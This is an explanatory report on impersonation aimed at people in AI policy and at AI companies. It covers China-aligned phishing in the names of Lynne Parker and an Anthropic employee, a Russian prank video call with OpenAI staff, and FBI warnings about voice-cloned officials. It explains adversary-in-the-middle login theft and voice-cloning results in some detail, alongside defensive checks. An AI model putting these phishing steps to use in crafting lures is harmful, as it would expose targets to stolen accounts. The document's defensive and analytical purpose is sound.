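# Impersonation of AI lab leaders, regulators and safety researchers: cases, data and safeguards

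## Impersonation, public personas and the AI decisions they touch

Impersonation means posing as a real person or organisation so that someone acts on their authority or the trust they have earned. AI company leaders, regulators and AI safety researchers often speak in public, in interviews, at hearings and on social media. Impostors can draw on that record for names, voices, contacts and believable reasons to get in touch.

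People in AI have been both impersonated and deceived by impostors. In July 2026, AI policy specialists received emails in the name of Lynne Parker, formerly principal deputy director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The security company Proofpoint attributed the emails to a China-aligned hacking group in its report *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). In another case that came to light the same year, three senior national security staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, talked by video for 17 minutes with Russian comedians they believed were Ukrainian officials, as Biddle reported in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (2026). Public information about a person can help an impostor copy or deceive them.

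Every approach needs a pretext, an invented reason for making contact. Alex Engler, a former White House official, received one of the Parker emails, which invited him to join a new AI policy project, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Iranian and North Korean hackers have approached policy experts as journalists or scholars, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' briefing *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*. Hackers who pose as a reporter they made up have a pretext but aren't impersonating anyone, since they aren't using a real person's reputation.

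Other frauds copy a company's branding without impersonating a particular person. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign that the company observed over three days in April 2026. The campaign used the branding of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to send messages about Claude accounts and collect logins. This kind of fraud is a useful baseline because it does not rely on interview footage or a famous employee, so it would continue even if the leaders of AI companies never spoke in public.

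### Four ways to borrow an identity

The simplest way to impersonate someone is to write under a name or address that looks right. Email senders can set their display name to anything, and a fraudster can register a web domain one letter away from a real one. Proofpoint's *Fraud Trends* lists both tricks, along with changing the reply-to field so that answers go to a different address from the one displayed. The FBI warned in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) that impostors on phones use public photographs and slightly altered names and contact details. The person being impersonated is not involved, so a single message to them at a known address exposes the impostor.

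Lookalike messages usually serve phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain logins, information or access. Spear phishing targets chosen individuals, smishing is phishing by text message, and vishing is phishing by voice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal guidelines on digital identity, defines phishing more narrowly in its *Glossary*, as luring someone to a counterfeit login service and taking the secrets they enter there. NIST uses a broader term, social engineering, for deceiving people into giving up information or access by winning their confidence. The OpenAI video call fits the broader term because the comedians wanted conversation.

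An impostor who takes over a real account can send messages from the right address, perhaps beneath years of real correspondence, so checking the address only adds to the reader's confidence. In a May 2025 alert, the FBI described impostors who posed as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, built rapport with their targets and then tried to get into the targets' personal accounts. By December the FBI was warning that they also asked targets for an authentication code, which let them sync their own device with the target's contact list. An impostor who began with only a false name then has a list of people who trust the victim, and possibly the victim's account to write to them from.

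Out-of-band verification still works against a hijacked account. It is a check through a separate channel already known to be genuine, such as a phone call to a number on file. Companies have faced both lookalike and hijacked accounts for years in business email compromise (BEC), fraud that uses a spoofed or hijacked business identity to redirect a payment or obtain data.

Newer tools add synthetic voices and faces. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Experiments suggest that clones fool people often, but far from always. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 celebrities with a commercial speech program, making each clone from one clip of a YouTube interview or podcast. The recordings in their collection averaged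 11.6 seconds. Listeners heard a real recording followed by a second one and were asked whether the same person was speaking. They said yes 59% of the time when the second recording was a clone of the first speaker, 69% when it was a different real recording of that speaker, and 26% when it was a real recording of somebody else.

The clone scored ten points lower than the real voice, which failed nearly a third of the time. An earlier study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found clones more convincing. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of the evidence on voice and identity, listeners in that study judged a clone and its human original to be the same person on about 80% of trials, and correctly identified AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time.

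Neither figure measures how often scam calls succeed. The volunteers knew they were judging a voice, and in Tang and Groh's test they failed to name the first speaker in about 78% of judgments. A colleague would know the voice better, but would hear it over the phone during a plausible conversation, with no second recording to compare it with and no particular reason to make the comparison.

The remaining way is an introduction from a deceived intermediary. Wilkins recounts in *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (2026) that one of the comedians said arranging the OpenAI meeting was simple. They contacted a senior Ukrainian official working in San Francisco, who offered to set it up. By this account, the intermediary was real and acted in good faith, so OpenAI's staff could have confirmed the official's identity and still learned nothing about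 the men who would appear on the screen. The host assumes that the introducer has checked who the newcomer is, but the introducer has taken the newcomer at his word. The FBI's December 2025 alert also warns that impostors ask victims to introduce them to people the victims know.

Real campaigns combine these methods. The impostors in the FBI's alerts first texted their targets under a false name, added synthetic voices, moved the conversation to an encrypted app almost immediately, and then tried to get codes, documents, money or introductions.

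### Who is asking, and whether they may ask

Authentication establishes that a person or message is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation establishes that an authenticated person may order the action they request. People often confuse the two, and many impersonations depend on that confusion.

Suppose an executive at an AI company phones the engineer on duty and asks her to release a new model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT) to the public. She authenticates him by calling back on the number in the company directory. She still refuses, because company rules also require the head of safety's consent for a release. She would refuse an impostor for the same reason, even one with a flawless clone of the executive's voice and control of his phone line.

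The rule in the example is two-person approval, which means that two people must consent to an action and each must be authenticated separately. The separate authentication matters most, because if the engineer accepts the executive's assurance that the head of safety has already agreed, a single successful impersonation is again enough to get the action approved.

Rules of this kind protect actions that require approval, and answering questions in a conversation usually doesn't. Nobody on the OpenAI call needed a second signature to answer a question, and the comedians wanted the answers. When the harm comes from what people disclose, protection depends almost entirely on authenticating the other party before the conversation starts.

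### What a public record supplies

A public persona is everything that anyone can learn about a person in public, including samples of their voice and face. If a clip of about twelve seconds is enough for a commercial voice-cloning program, an official with one recorded panel discussion may be nearly as easy to clone as a chief executive with hundreds of hours of interviews. Greater fame therefore improves a cloned voice less than one might expect. It may do more to improve a forged video or to make an audience willing to believe the impersonation.

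It also supplies examples of a person's writing style, through posts, papers and newsletters, though style is easier to approximate than to copy exactly. Engler said the email from the false Parker felt "slightly, nebulously off", and he discovered the impersonation by checking with others in the field.

Public sources such as author lists, staff pages and conference programmes also reveal a person's known contacts and current concerns. The concerns may be the most valuable to an impostor, because they supply the pretext. In February 2026, as Stan reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026), the group behind the Parker emails posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, a request such an analyst might well expect. The FBI noticed the same tactic in the campaign against officials,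 where impostors opened with a subject the target knew well. Impostors can also use a published speaking engagement of the person they are impersonating to explain why they are writing from an unfamiliar number or cannot take a call.

Imitating someone's public persona does not give an impersonator the person's signing keys, control of their accounts, or private knowledge such as what two colleagues agreed last week. A signing key is a secret number needed to put a digital signature on a message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

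NIST groups the means of authentication into something you know, something you have and something you are, and these categories show fairly well where a public figure is exposed. Voice and face are part of what you are, and anyone can record them. Some of what a public figure knows, such as old employers and family names, is also public. Someone who only reads and listens cannot get what the person has, such as a hardware key. The FBI's advice that families agree on a secret word follows the same reasoning, since the word does not appear in any interview. Account takeover can expose private knowledge too, because a hijacked mailbox can hold years of it.

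The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. An AI executive whose real remarks leak can say that the recording is a deepfake, and every convincing forgery makes that excuse easier to believe. Digital signatures provide non-repudiation, NIST's term for protection against false denial, but only for things people choose to sign, which don't include embarrassing phone calls.

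### The decisions at stake

Impersonating an AI figure can affect people outside the conversation because such figures influence decisions about model releases, incident response and policy. A company's senior executives decide whether to release or withdraw a model, usually after hearing from the staff who tested it. When something goes wrong, the company's security and safety teams run the response, and in some places the law also requires the company to report to a regulator. Legislators and government agencies make policy, with a good deal of advice from think tanks, universities and the companies themselves.

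A false order could in principle lead a lab to release or withdraw a model, and someone posing as a regulator could collect confidential details of an incident while the company was still trying to contain it. These are possibilities, but impersonation aimed at policy has already been reported. Suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the US House of Representatives' committee on China, in messages to people involved in US-China trade negotiations, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). The recipients included government agencies, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government.

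Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the Parker campaign, including experts on AI regulation and export controls. It concluded that the hackers were more interested in how the United States makes policy than in stealing technology, a reasonable but indirect inference from the choice of targets. Reading an adviser's email can also show a foreign government what policy may be coming, but that is less serious than steering the policy.

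It is unclear how much of the risk comes from the impersonated person being publicly known and how much from weak checking. Two questions help to separate these causes in any given case. Would the attempt have failed if only the person's name and job title had been public? Would it have failed if the target had made one ordinary check, such as calling a known number?

The fraud figures suggest that weak checking is the larger problem. Companies and individuals reported $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, according to the FBI. The bureau linked just over $30 million of that, about 1%, to AI-generated emails and voice cloning, as reported in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI warns that AI's share may be understated, and it could be a good deal higher because victims often cannot tell whether a voice or an email was synthetic.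 The AI policy cases give some evidence that public information also helps impersonators, since Engler and the other targets do work that anyone can look up, and the pretexts suited that work.

If impersonation succeeds mainly because its targets are so publicly exposed, the remedy is for AI leaders, officials and researchers to say less in public, which is a serious drawback when their jobs include explaining themselves. If weak checking is the main cause, they can keep speaking publicly, and the remedy is to confirm requests by phone and require a second signature.

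## Phishing of US AI policy experts in borrowed names, 2026

The emails in Lynne Parker's name came from a group that Proofpoint calls TA419. Security companies use such labels because they can often link several attacks to one source without knowing who it is. Mascellino (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that TA419 has been trying to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Proofpoint's report of 1 October 2026 was the first public account of the group. Proofpoint regards the group's interest in AI as an extension of its older interests in defence, energy and foreign policy.

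### Three borrowed names

The February 2026 email sent in the name of a senior Anthropic employee had the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", according to Markovic's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US government over military use of its AI. The company did not want its AI deciding to kill without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). A company in that position might well ask outside experts for feedback, and an analyst who followed the dispute would have had opinions ready.

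On 8 July the group began writing as Parker, and it later switched to Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails offered a seat on an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or a part in a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI supply chains and export controls, the US limits on selling sensitive technology abroad. The hackers had made up both the advisory committee and the report.

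Each name suited the offer. Parker had left the White House after it published its AI plan, and with her contacts she could easily have been gathering experts for something new. She also no longer had a government email address, so a message from a private one would not have looked strange. Crebo-Rediker used to be an economist at the State Department, so a report on export controls would have been ordinary work for her.

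Published descriptions of the emails mention no payment, deadline or demand for secrecy, which are the signs that anti-fraud training usually teaches people to look for. Instead, the hackers asked the experts to share their expertise. People who work on policy often get such requests from near-strangers and answer them as part of the job.

The hackers used very little of the public personas of the people they impersonated. None of the accounts of these campaigns mentions a cloned voice or a false video, and the hackers needed to know no more about Parker than a two-line biography would contain. The emails would have worked about as well if Parker and Crebo-Rediker had never given an interview. The hackers probably relied more on public information about the recipients, since they had to find out who worked on AI regulation or export controls and what those people would be pleased to be asked.

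### From a reply to a stolen login

The first emails contained no links. Proofpoint's researchers said the purpose was "to build rapport and solicit a response from the target" (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). Mail filters, which look for dangerous links and attachments, also had nothing to detect. Only people who replied received the link, so there were fewer copies for a security company to notice.

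Once a target replied, the hackers sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information. The link hid its destination and passed through several other addresses. Markovic describes a fake loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, behind which the hackers' site checked that the visitor was human. Many ordinary websites run such checks, but here they would also keep out some of the automated scanners that security companies use.

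The visitor then saw what looked like a OneDrive folder of documents. Clicking on a document opened what looked like a Microsoft login page in a new Chrome window. The hackers had drawn this window inside their own web page with a modified open-source tool, so they controlled any address shown at the top of it. The page's true address appeared only in the real browser's address bar.

Many organisations protect accounts with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a one-time code sent to the user's phone. The code is good protection against a thief who has bought or guessed a password, because the thief doesn't have the phone.

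It fails against adversary-in-the-middle phishing, in which the attacker's server stands between the victim and the real service and passes information between them. In the case of a TA419 target, the login would go as follows:

1. The target types a password into the false window, and the hackers' server sends it on to Microsoft.
2. Microsoft accepts the password and asks for the code, as it would in any login.
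3. The target types the code into the false window, and the hackers' software submits it to Microsoft at once, while it is still valid.
4. Microsoft completes the login and issues a session cookie, a piece of data that lets a browser stay logged in without giving the password and code again. The cookie goes to the hackers' server.

Microsoft received the right password and the right code at the right moment, so the login looked correct. The code confirmed that the account's owner was taking part, but not that she was on Microsoft's page. The code's short life didn't prevent the attack, because the relay takes seconds. According to Mascellino, the login would also pass conditional access checks, the extra rules an organisation sets for which logins to accept. The hackers' software accepted the "Keep me signed in" option on the victim's behalf to make the stolen session last longer.

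Proofpoint recommended login methods such as passkeys, which work only at the genuine site's address, so a fake page gets nothing it can pass on. It advised individuals to treat unexpected approaches about their own subject as a "plausible pretext stage" and to verify them through a separate medium. Alex Engler did something close to that when he asked others in the field about his email from the false Parker. He checked at the invitation stage, which is the best time, because by the time a login window appears, the target has already decided that the correspondent is genuine and the remaining steps look like routine office software.

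### How much the evidence supports

Proofpoint did not name the targets, who numbered fewer than ten and worked for a handful of organisations. According to the version of the Reuters story that ChinaTechNews carried, Reuters identified one target as Engler, who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, and Parker told the agency she knew of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name. The real number of targets could be higher, because a security company mostly sees messages sent to its own customers.

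Proofpoint documented a capable phishing attempt, but nobody has shown that the emails worked. Otto (2026) noted in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that Proofpoint's report did not identify victims or state whether the hackers had got into any accounts. Mascellino's statement that TA419 "walks away with the session cookies" could suggest that the theft succeeded, but Markovic says more carefully that the hackers' kit is designed to capture the cookies. Engler, the one target known by name, recognised the fraud.

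Reports also differ over what the hackers sent. Stan wrote that some of the later messages carried files containing malware. Markovic, Mascellino and Otto, who follow the emails step by step, describe only the fake login page. Their account is safer to rely on, particularly since Stan gets Crebo-Rediker's first name wrong.

The attribution to China is plausible but less direct than some headlines imply. Markovic's title calls the hackers "Chinese spies", and Greig describes the groups as "Chinese government-backed" in his opening, though he adds "allegedly". Proofpoint uses the term "China-aligned", and Otto notes that its report does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

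Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware the group has used, the servers behind the attacks, and the choice of targets, which matches what Chinese intelligence is known to want. The malware and servers are stronger evidence than the targets, since many governments would like to know what the US plans to do about AI. The company published technical traces of the campaign, so other investigators can search their own records for the same servers. Proofpoint also uses the targets twice, to help identify the hackers and to infer that they were seeking information about policy.

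Proofpoint sells email security and protection against account takeover, so it benefits when people worry about phishing. That interest matters less here than it might. Engler and Parker independently confirmed to Reuters that false emails went out, which is good evidence that the campaign happened, but not of who ran it. A company trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to publish a figure below ten, and Proofpoint's advice to individuals requires no product.

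### Other senders, other identities

Chinese hackers had already tried a similar approach in July and August 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), Proofpoint found that a group it calls TA415 posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, and as the US-China Business Council. This was very probably the same operation that sent messages in Moolenaar's name to people involved in trade negotiations. The group wrote mainly to people and organisations concerned with US-China relations, trade and economic policy.

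Lobbyists, law firms and trade groups have stronger professional reasons to reply quickly to a sitting committee chair than to a former official such as Parker. This gives someone impersonating the chair an advantage. But a legislator's office has a published telephone number, and any recipient could have called it to check.

TA415 tried to gain access to the recipients' computers through the remote-access feature of VS Code, Microsoft's program for writing software. Better login methods would have done little to prevent this. A call to the committee would have stopped both TA415 and TA419.

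In an older case, hackers posed as a ChatGPT user instead of borrowing a known name. OpenAI's October 2024 report *Influence and cyber operations* described the group, SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected was based in China. The group emailed OpenAI employees asking for help and attached a file that supposedly showed the problem. Opening the file would have installed a program for controlling the computer remotely. OpenAI's security systems blocked the messages before they reached the employees' work inboxes.

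SweetSpecter put the malicious file in its first message, where a filter could catch it. TA419 held its link back until the target had replied, so it had to give the target a reason to reply. Using Parker's name gave policy experts that reason. A stranger with a software problem would have had a harder time getting a reply, although support staff do routinely answer strangers.

The April 2026 mass mailing that Microsoft described was at the opposite extreme. Its senders used Anthropic's branding and didn't need to impersonate an individual, because Claude users expect occasional notices about their accounts and company notices normally come without a person's name. A mass mailing can also be profitable even if it fools very few recipients. A group targeting fewer than ten specialists needs a much higher success rate, which is a good reason to spend effort on a real name, a suitable topic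 and several rounds of correspondence.

This suggests that borrowing a well-known name helps hackers most in small, patient campaigns against people who choose their correspondents carefully. Even in this campaign, the hackers used the names only to get a first reply.

### What an expert's account could give

Proofpoint links the hackers' interest in policy to US-China rivalry over export controls and distillation (training one AI model on another's outputs). Parker told Reuters she would not be surprised if the aim was to get people in the field to reveal their policy plans.

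Officials and legislative staff often consult outside specialists before a proposal is public, so an expert's mailbox may hold drafts, comments on drafts, and frank messages about who supports what. Early notice alone could be valuable. A Chinese company that learned of a planned limit on chip sales could place its orders before the limit took effect, and the Chinese government could lobby against the limit before it was settled. A Microsoft 365 login may also open files that other people have shared with the victim, so one successful phish could expose their work too.

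The second possible use is to write to the next target from the stolen account. No source reports that TA419 has done this; it is an inference from what other groups do. North Korea's Kimsuky group has stolen logins from think tanks and academics and used them in wider espionage, according to Paul Hastings. In September 2026 Ahmed reported in *Hackers Use Hijacked University Emails to Scam Students, Pose as FBI Agent* that Proofpoint had found ordinary scammers using hijacked university accounts for false job offers and gift card fraud.

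A third possibility is that the hackers who steal the login hand it to someone else. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, describes in *Tall Tales* a China-aligned group that impersonates known individuals and probably focuses entirely on getting into email accounts. The researchers suggest that it may be a contractor, with other groups carrying out the surveillance or harassment that follows. They do not identify it as TA419. But if TA419 works the same way, a lack of follow-up emails from it would be poor evidence that a stolen account had gone unused.

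Hijacked accounts would also weaken the check that protected Engler. If hackers had had access to the mailbox of a colleague he consulted, they could have posed as the colleague and answered an emailed question by saying that the committee was real and that they had just joined it. A phone call to the colleague, or to Parker herself, would have avoided that problem.

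## The false Ukrainian official who met OpenAI staff

Calling a known number is a good way to check someone's identity because the caller decides whom to reach. OpenAI's staff also spoke live with a man they believed was a Ukrainian official, but someone else had set up the meeting, and the man was an impostor.

The OpenAI staff expected to meet Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, but instead met Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, Russian comedians who perform as Vovan and Lexus and have made prank calls to famous people since 2011. Biddle, reporting for the news site The Intercept on 11 November 2026, identified the OpenAI participants as Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy, Caroline Zier, the lead for strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton, who handles national security work in Europe. Baker and Zier had held senior posts at the US Defense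 Department, and Crampton had worked in the European Union and the United Nations, so they probably had more practice dealing with foreign officials than most people at AI companies.

The pair's pranks have often suited Russian foreign policy. Critics have accused them of working with the Russian government, which they deny.

### An introduction in place of a check

Almost all public information about how the meeting was arranged comes from the pranksters. They say they were already posing as Umerov when they contacted the Ukrainian official in San Francisco who arranged it, and that the official had been trying to build links with OpenAI through Ukrainians living in California. According to Vesti.ru's *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как разыграли руководство OpenAI*, a Russian state media report of an interview with the pair, the official was already in touch with Baker and wanted Umerov to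 persuade the company to give Ukraine its most advanced models and AI for military use, as well as ordinary civilian products.

The pair gave further details to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) for *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). They said that before the meeting, the official sent the false Umerov a briefing paper in Ukrainian about bringing frontier AI models into Ukraine's defence. After weeks of arrangements, Crampton sent an invitation to a Google video call.

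If this is accurate, the impostors hardly needed to invent a pretext, because a real official supplied the subject, the contact and the reason for meeting. He may also have been the first person to disclose information, since the briefing paper presumably set out what Ukraine wanted.

Understandably, nobody in the chain stopped to check. The official thought that a very senior colleague had taken an interest in his project, and asking an intelligence chief to prove his identity would have been awkward. OpenAI received a request from someone Baker already dealt with, on a subject he had been pursuing for some time. Weeks of scheduling can also be mistaken for vetting. OpenAI issued the invitation itself, so the link was genuine and a security filter had nothing to catch, but the link couldn't show the host who would use it.

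The pranksters have reasons to make all this sound easy and to embarrass Ukrainian officials. They have not publicly named the official, and the Ukrainian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Biddle. They told several outlets much the same story, but this adds little support because every account came from the same two men. Official documents provide better support by confirming that the pair used a similar route in an earlier hoax.

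### The call to the Federal Reserve

In January 2023 the pair posed as Volodymyr Zelensky and talked by video for about 30 minutes with Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. The journalist Jason Leopold later obtained staff emails and an inspector general's report through freedom of information requests, and discussed them in *How Russian Tricksters Duped the US Fed Chief* (2025), an episode of Bloomberg's podcast *Disclosure*.

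On 10 January Powell's assistant received an email in the name of Kyrylo Tymoshenko, deputy head of Zelensky's office. The writer mentioned that Zelensky had just held a productive talk with Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), and an exchange with the ECB appeared lower in the thread. The assistant answered within four minutes. Fed staff took the ECB exchange as verification, but the pranksters had fooled Lagarde too.

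The Fed's international finance division contacted the Treasury Department, as it was supposed to, and nobody raised concerns, but the procedure did not include confirming who had made the request. The inspector general found that no person or group at the Fed had sole responsibility for verifying foreigners who asked to talk to its leaders. Powell told investigators that the job belonged to international finance, whose staff were comfortable because Lagarde had talked to the same person.

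There were warning signs in the emails, which came from addresses at ukr.net and zelenskiy.team, according to the technology news site The Stack. Government offices rarely use such domains. The real Tymoshenko had also left his post the day before the call. Powell noticed that the supposed Zelensky spoke better English than he had expected and seemed to be reading from a script.

Three days after the call, the impostors asked the Fed to connect Zelensky with Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, and the assistant passed on her contact details. On 8 February the Treasury phoned the Ukrainian embassy and learned that Zelensky had never requested a meeting. Two days later, Powell's assistant wrote to Lagarde's office, which had earlier reassured the Fed. Her staff confirmed that their own call had taken place, but they were no longer sure whom they had dealt with and advised extra caution about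 anything from Tymoshenko.

Leopold could not establish whether the pranksters used a deepfake on Powell. His co-host, the lawyer Matt Topic, thought the impostor sounded nothing like Zelensky, which is some evidence against a good voice clone. The pranksters were reaching senior politicians years before voice cloning became cheap and easy to use. They tricked Boris Johnson in 2018, when he was Britain's foreign secretary (Fortune, 2023). In 2019 they talked with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for 15 minutes while posing as the newly elected Zelensky.

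The most worrying of the earlier calls came in November 2022, on the night a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, was phoning other leaders, and between those calls he talked for seven and a half minutes with someone posing as Emmanuel Macron. He told the impostor that he did not want a war with Russia. Officials have little time to check callers during an emergency, and they expect to hear from unusual people.

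Kuznetsov and Stolyarov told 红星新闻 that politicians and large companies are easier to reach than film or music stars, whose managers and agents turn strangers away. They said politicians are usually more willing to accept an online meeting when an intermediary arranges it. This fits the Fed's experience, because the Fed had not assigned anyone to screen out strangers.

### Why knowing Umerov did not help

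Powell suggested to the investigators that someone at the Fed should call the embassy if a foreign official the chair had no existing relationship with got in touch. This rule seems too narrow, because it would have exempted Baker and Zier. Both said on the OpenAI call that they had met Umerov before and were pleased to be talking to him again, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Biddle's reporting, *OpenAI Staff Fooled by Russian Pranksters Posing as Ukrainian Intelligence Chief* (2026).

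The false Umerov kept his camera off for the whole call. Zier said she was glad to hear his voice again, although she couldn't see him. A blank screen might normally have made people wary, but the intelligence chief of a country at war has obvious reasons not to show his face or surroundings.

That left the voice as a way to identify the caller. No source establishes how well Baker or Zier knew the official's voice, and a few meetings would not have given them much to go on. In Tang and Groh's experiment, some listeners mistook one real person for another moments after hearing the first voice. The OpenAI staff had to rely on memory over a video link, after weeks of arrangements had led them to expect the official. No source establishes that the pranksters used AI to alter the voice, and they may not have needed to.

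Zier's having met Umerov may even have made matters worse, because it is harder to ask an acquaintance than a stranger for proof of identity. Once she had greeted the impostor as someone she knew, doubting him would have meant admitting a mistake in front of colleagues.

But Baker and Zier could also have checked in a way Powell could not, by asking about something from an earlier meeting that an impostor could not have looked up. They could have written to Umerov using any contact details they had kept. OpenAI also employed someone in Washington who had worked with the Delta team in Ukraine's defence ministry and could perhaps have asked former colleagues whether the request was real. No account of the episode mentions any of these checks.

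### What the staff told him

The false Umerov asked whether OpenAI could provide Ukraine with AI for offensive military use. Crampton said the company wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can with Ukraine" but might not be able to get there straight away. He described a "general reluctance" among many senior people about getting too involved in offensive uses. He said part of his team's job was to explain that offence and defence are "not necessarily distinguishable from each other under certain circumstances".

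Wilkins quotes a blunter version, in which many of the company's leaders would not want its technology used in offensive operations at all. The wording differs enough that it may have been translated into another language and back. The Intercept's version, which describes reluctance rather than refusal, is safer to rely on.

Baker said OpenAI had been in contact with the Pentagon about helping Ukraine. The staff also mentioned a new partnership with Ukraine's defence ministry, which they handled mainly through the colleague in Washington.

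Some of the conversation concerned Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. *От защиты к испытаниям на взлом* (2026), published by Life.ru, a Russian outlet that receives state funding, draws on material that the pranksters published. It reports Crampton as saying that Ukrainian specialists had already used a model called Daybreak Blue to find vulnerabilities, check repairs and clean up after cyberattacks. The next step might be Daybreak Red, which allows more aggressive testing of one's own systems by simulated attack. Zier said that protecting access with hardware keys would make it much harder for the Russians to compromise the model. This probably gave the two Russian pranksters little useful information, since a hardware key still works when an attacker knows about it.

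Much of this was already public. Vesti.ru had reported in September that OpenAI would give Kyiv access to Daybreak, and Life.ru acknowledges that the company had confirmed its work with Ukraine's digital ministry on protecting civilian systems. The contact with the defence ministry, the talks with the Pentagon and the disagreement inside OpenAI look more sensitive. The disagreement may be the most useful to an outsider, because it could show which people at the company to press and which arguments they were hearing.

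The phrase "military secrets" in Wilkins's headline goes further than the evidence. Bot Mutiny points out that The Intercept did not report whether the staff had disclosed any non-public information. Even a formal investigation might not settle the question. The Fed inspector general's office interviewed 11 employees, including Powell, about the hoax there, and considered whether his remarks on interest rates had revealed confidential information. One interviewee thought they at least appeared to. Powell disagreed, because markets already expected the two increases he had mentioned, and the investigators found no violation of law or policy. The public knows this because the Fed is a government body whose records journalists can request. OpenAI is a private company, so outsiders may never see a comparable account.

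The recording calls for some caution because the pranksters made it and chose what to publish. The Fed said the Powell video appeared to have been edited, and the 17-minute OpenAI recording may not include the whole conversation. However, OpenAI confirmed the prank, and its spokesperson's statement to Biddle did not dispute any of the quotations.

Nobody on the recording agreed to sell Ukraine anything, and no source reports that OpenAI has changed its plans because of the call. The pranksters told their Russian interviewer that they were especially pleased to have exposed the internal dispute over military AI, and that they hoped the company's aggressive zeal would now cool. Any effect of publishing the conversation is speculative. It could further the pranksters' aim by making OpenAI's staff warier of Ukrainian contacts, including genuine ones, or work against it by showing Ukrainian officials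 whom to persuade.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the company had begun a thorough investigation "weeks ago", worked with the relevant authorities, concluded that the call was a prank and acted to prevent similar situations. This timing suggests that somebody probably became suspicious before the recording was public. OpenAI has not explained who that was or what made them suspicious. The date of the call, the authorities involved and the new precautions are also unknown, so it is impossible to judge whether the same approach would fail today.

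OpenAI had some weeks to announce the hoax itself. Britain's Foreign Office disclosed a hoax by the same pair in June 2024, after they posed as the former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko in a video call with David Cameron, then foreign secretary. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, such as a request from investigators, and it may have warned others privately. But an official who believed he was working for Umerov could have offered the same introduction to other AI companies, and a public announcement would have reached all of them.

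## Fake messages and voices of senior US officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned of texts and voice messages falsely claiming to come from senior US officials, and said the campaign had begun that April. On 19 December, it updated the warning and traced the activity back to 2023. Impostors had posed as cabinet members, White House staff, members of Congress and senior state officials, and had written to officials' relatives and acquaintances as well as to other officials.

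CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* points out that, given the earlier date, some of this may have happened under the Biden administration. The FBI has not disclosed how many people or groups are involved, so the "campaign" may be several unconnected groups using the same method.

### From a text message to a request

In the FBI's example of a first text, the impostor proposes a call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and gives a number. The impostor can send such a text from a software-generated number that belongs to no particular subscriber. According to CyberScoop, the impostors say they want to move to an encrypted app because the topic is sensitive. In the version that the FBI described in May, the link that supposedly opened the new app was malicious.

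In the app, the impostor may ask about trade or security negotiations and then make an offer. The FBI's examples of offers include a meeting with the president and a possible nomination to a company's board.

The offer makes the next request look reasonable. Someone who expects to meet the president also expects security vetting, so a request for a copy of their passport would not seem odd. An impostor can also use the offer to ask for a wire transfer, an introduction or the code that exposes the target's contact list. Impostors who get the list use it to approach new targets, posing as the person they have just deceived or as someone the new target would expect to hear from.

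The request for a wire transfer suggests theft, while the request for views on trade policy suggests intelligence gathering, though a thief could also discuss trade policy to sound like a cabinet member.

### The false Susie Wiles

The first prominent case involved Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's White House chief of staff. On 29 May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business leaders had received texts and calls from someone using her name. The messages did not come from her number, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Some people heard a voice like hers, which AI may have generated.

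Wiles told colleagues she believed someone had hacked her personal phone and contact list, as Collins and Treene reported in *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers*. She suspected this because the impostor wrote only to prominent people on the list. Trump also said her phone had been breached, but nobody has publicly explained how. A thief could have obtained the list without breaking into the phone, for instance by using the kind of code the FBI later described.

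Several clues to the impersonation came from what the impostor said or wrote rather than how the voice sounded. According to the Journal's account, quoted by The Daily Wire, some lawmakers became suspicious when "Wiles" asked questions about Trump that the real Wiles could have answered herself. In one case the impostor asked for a cash transfer. The messages also contained broken grammar.

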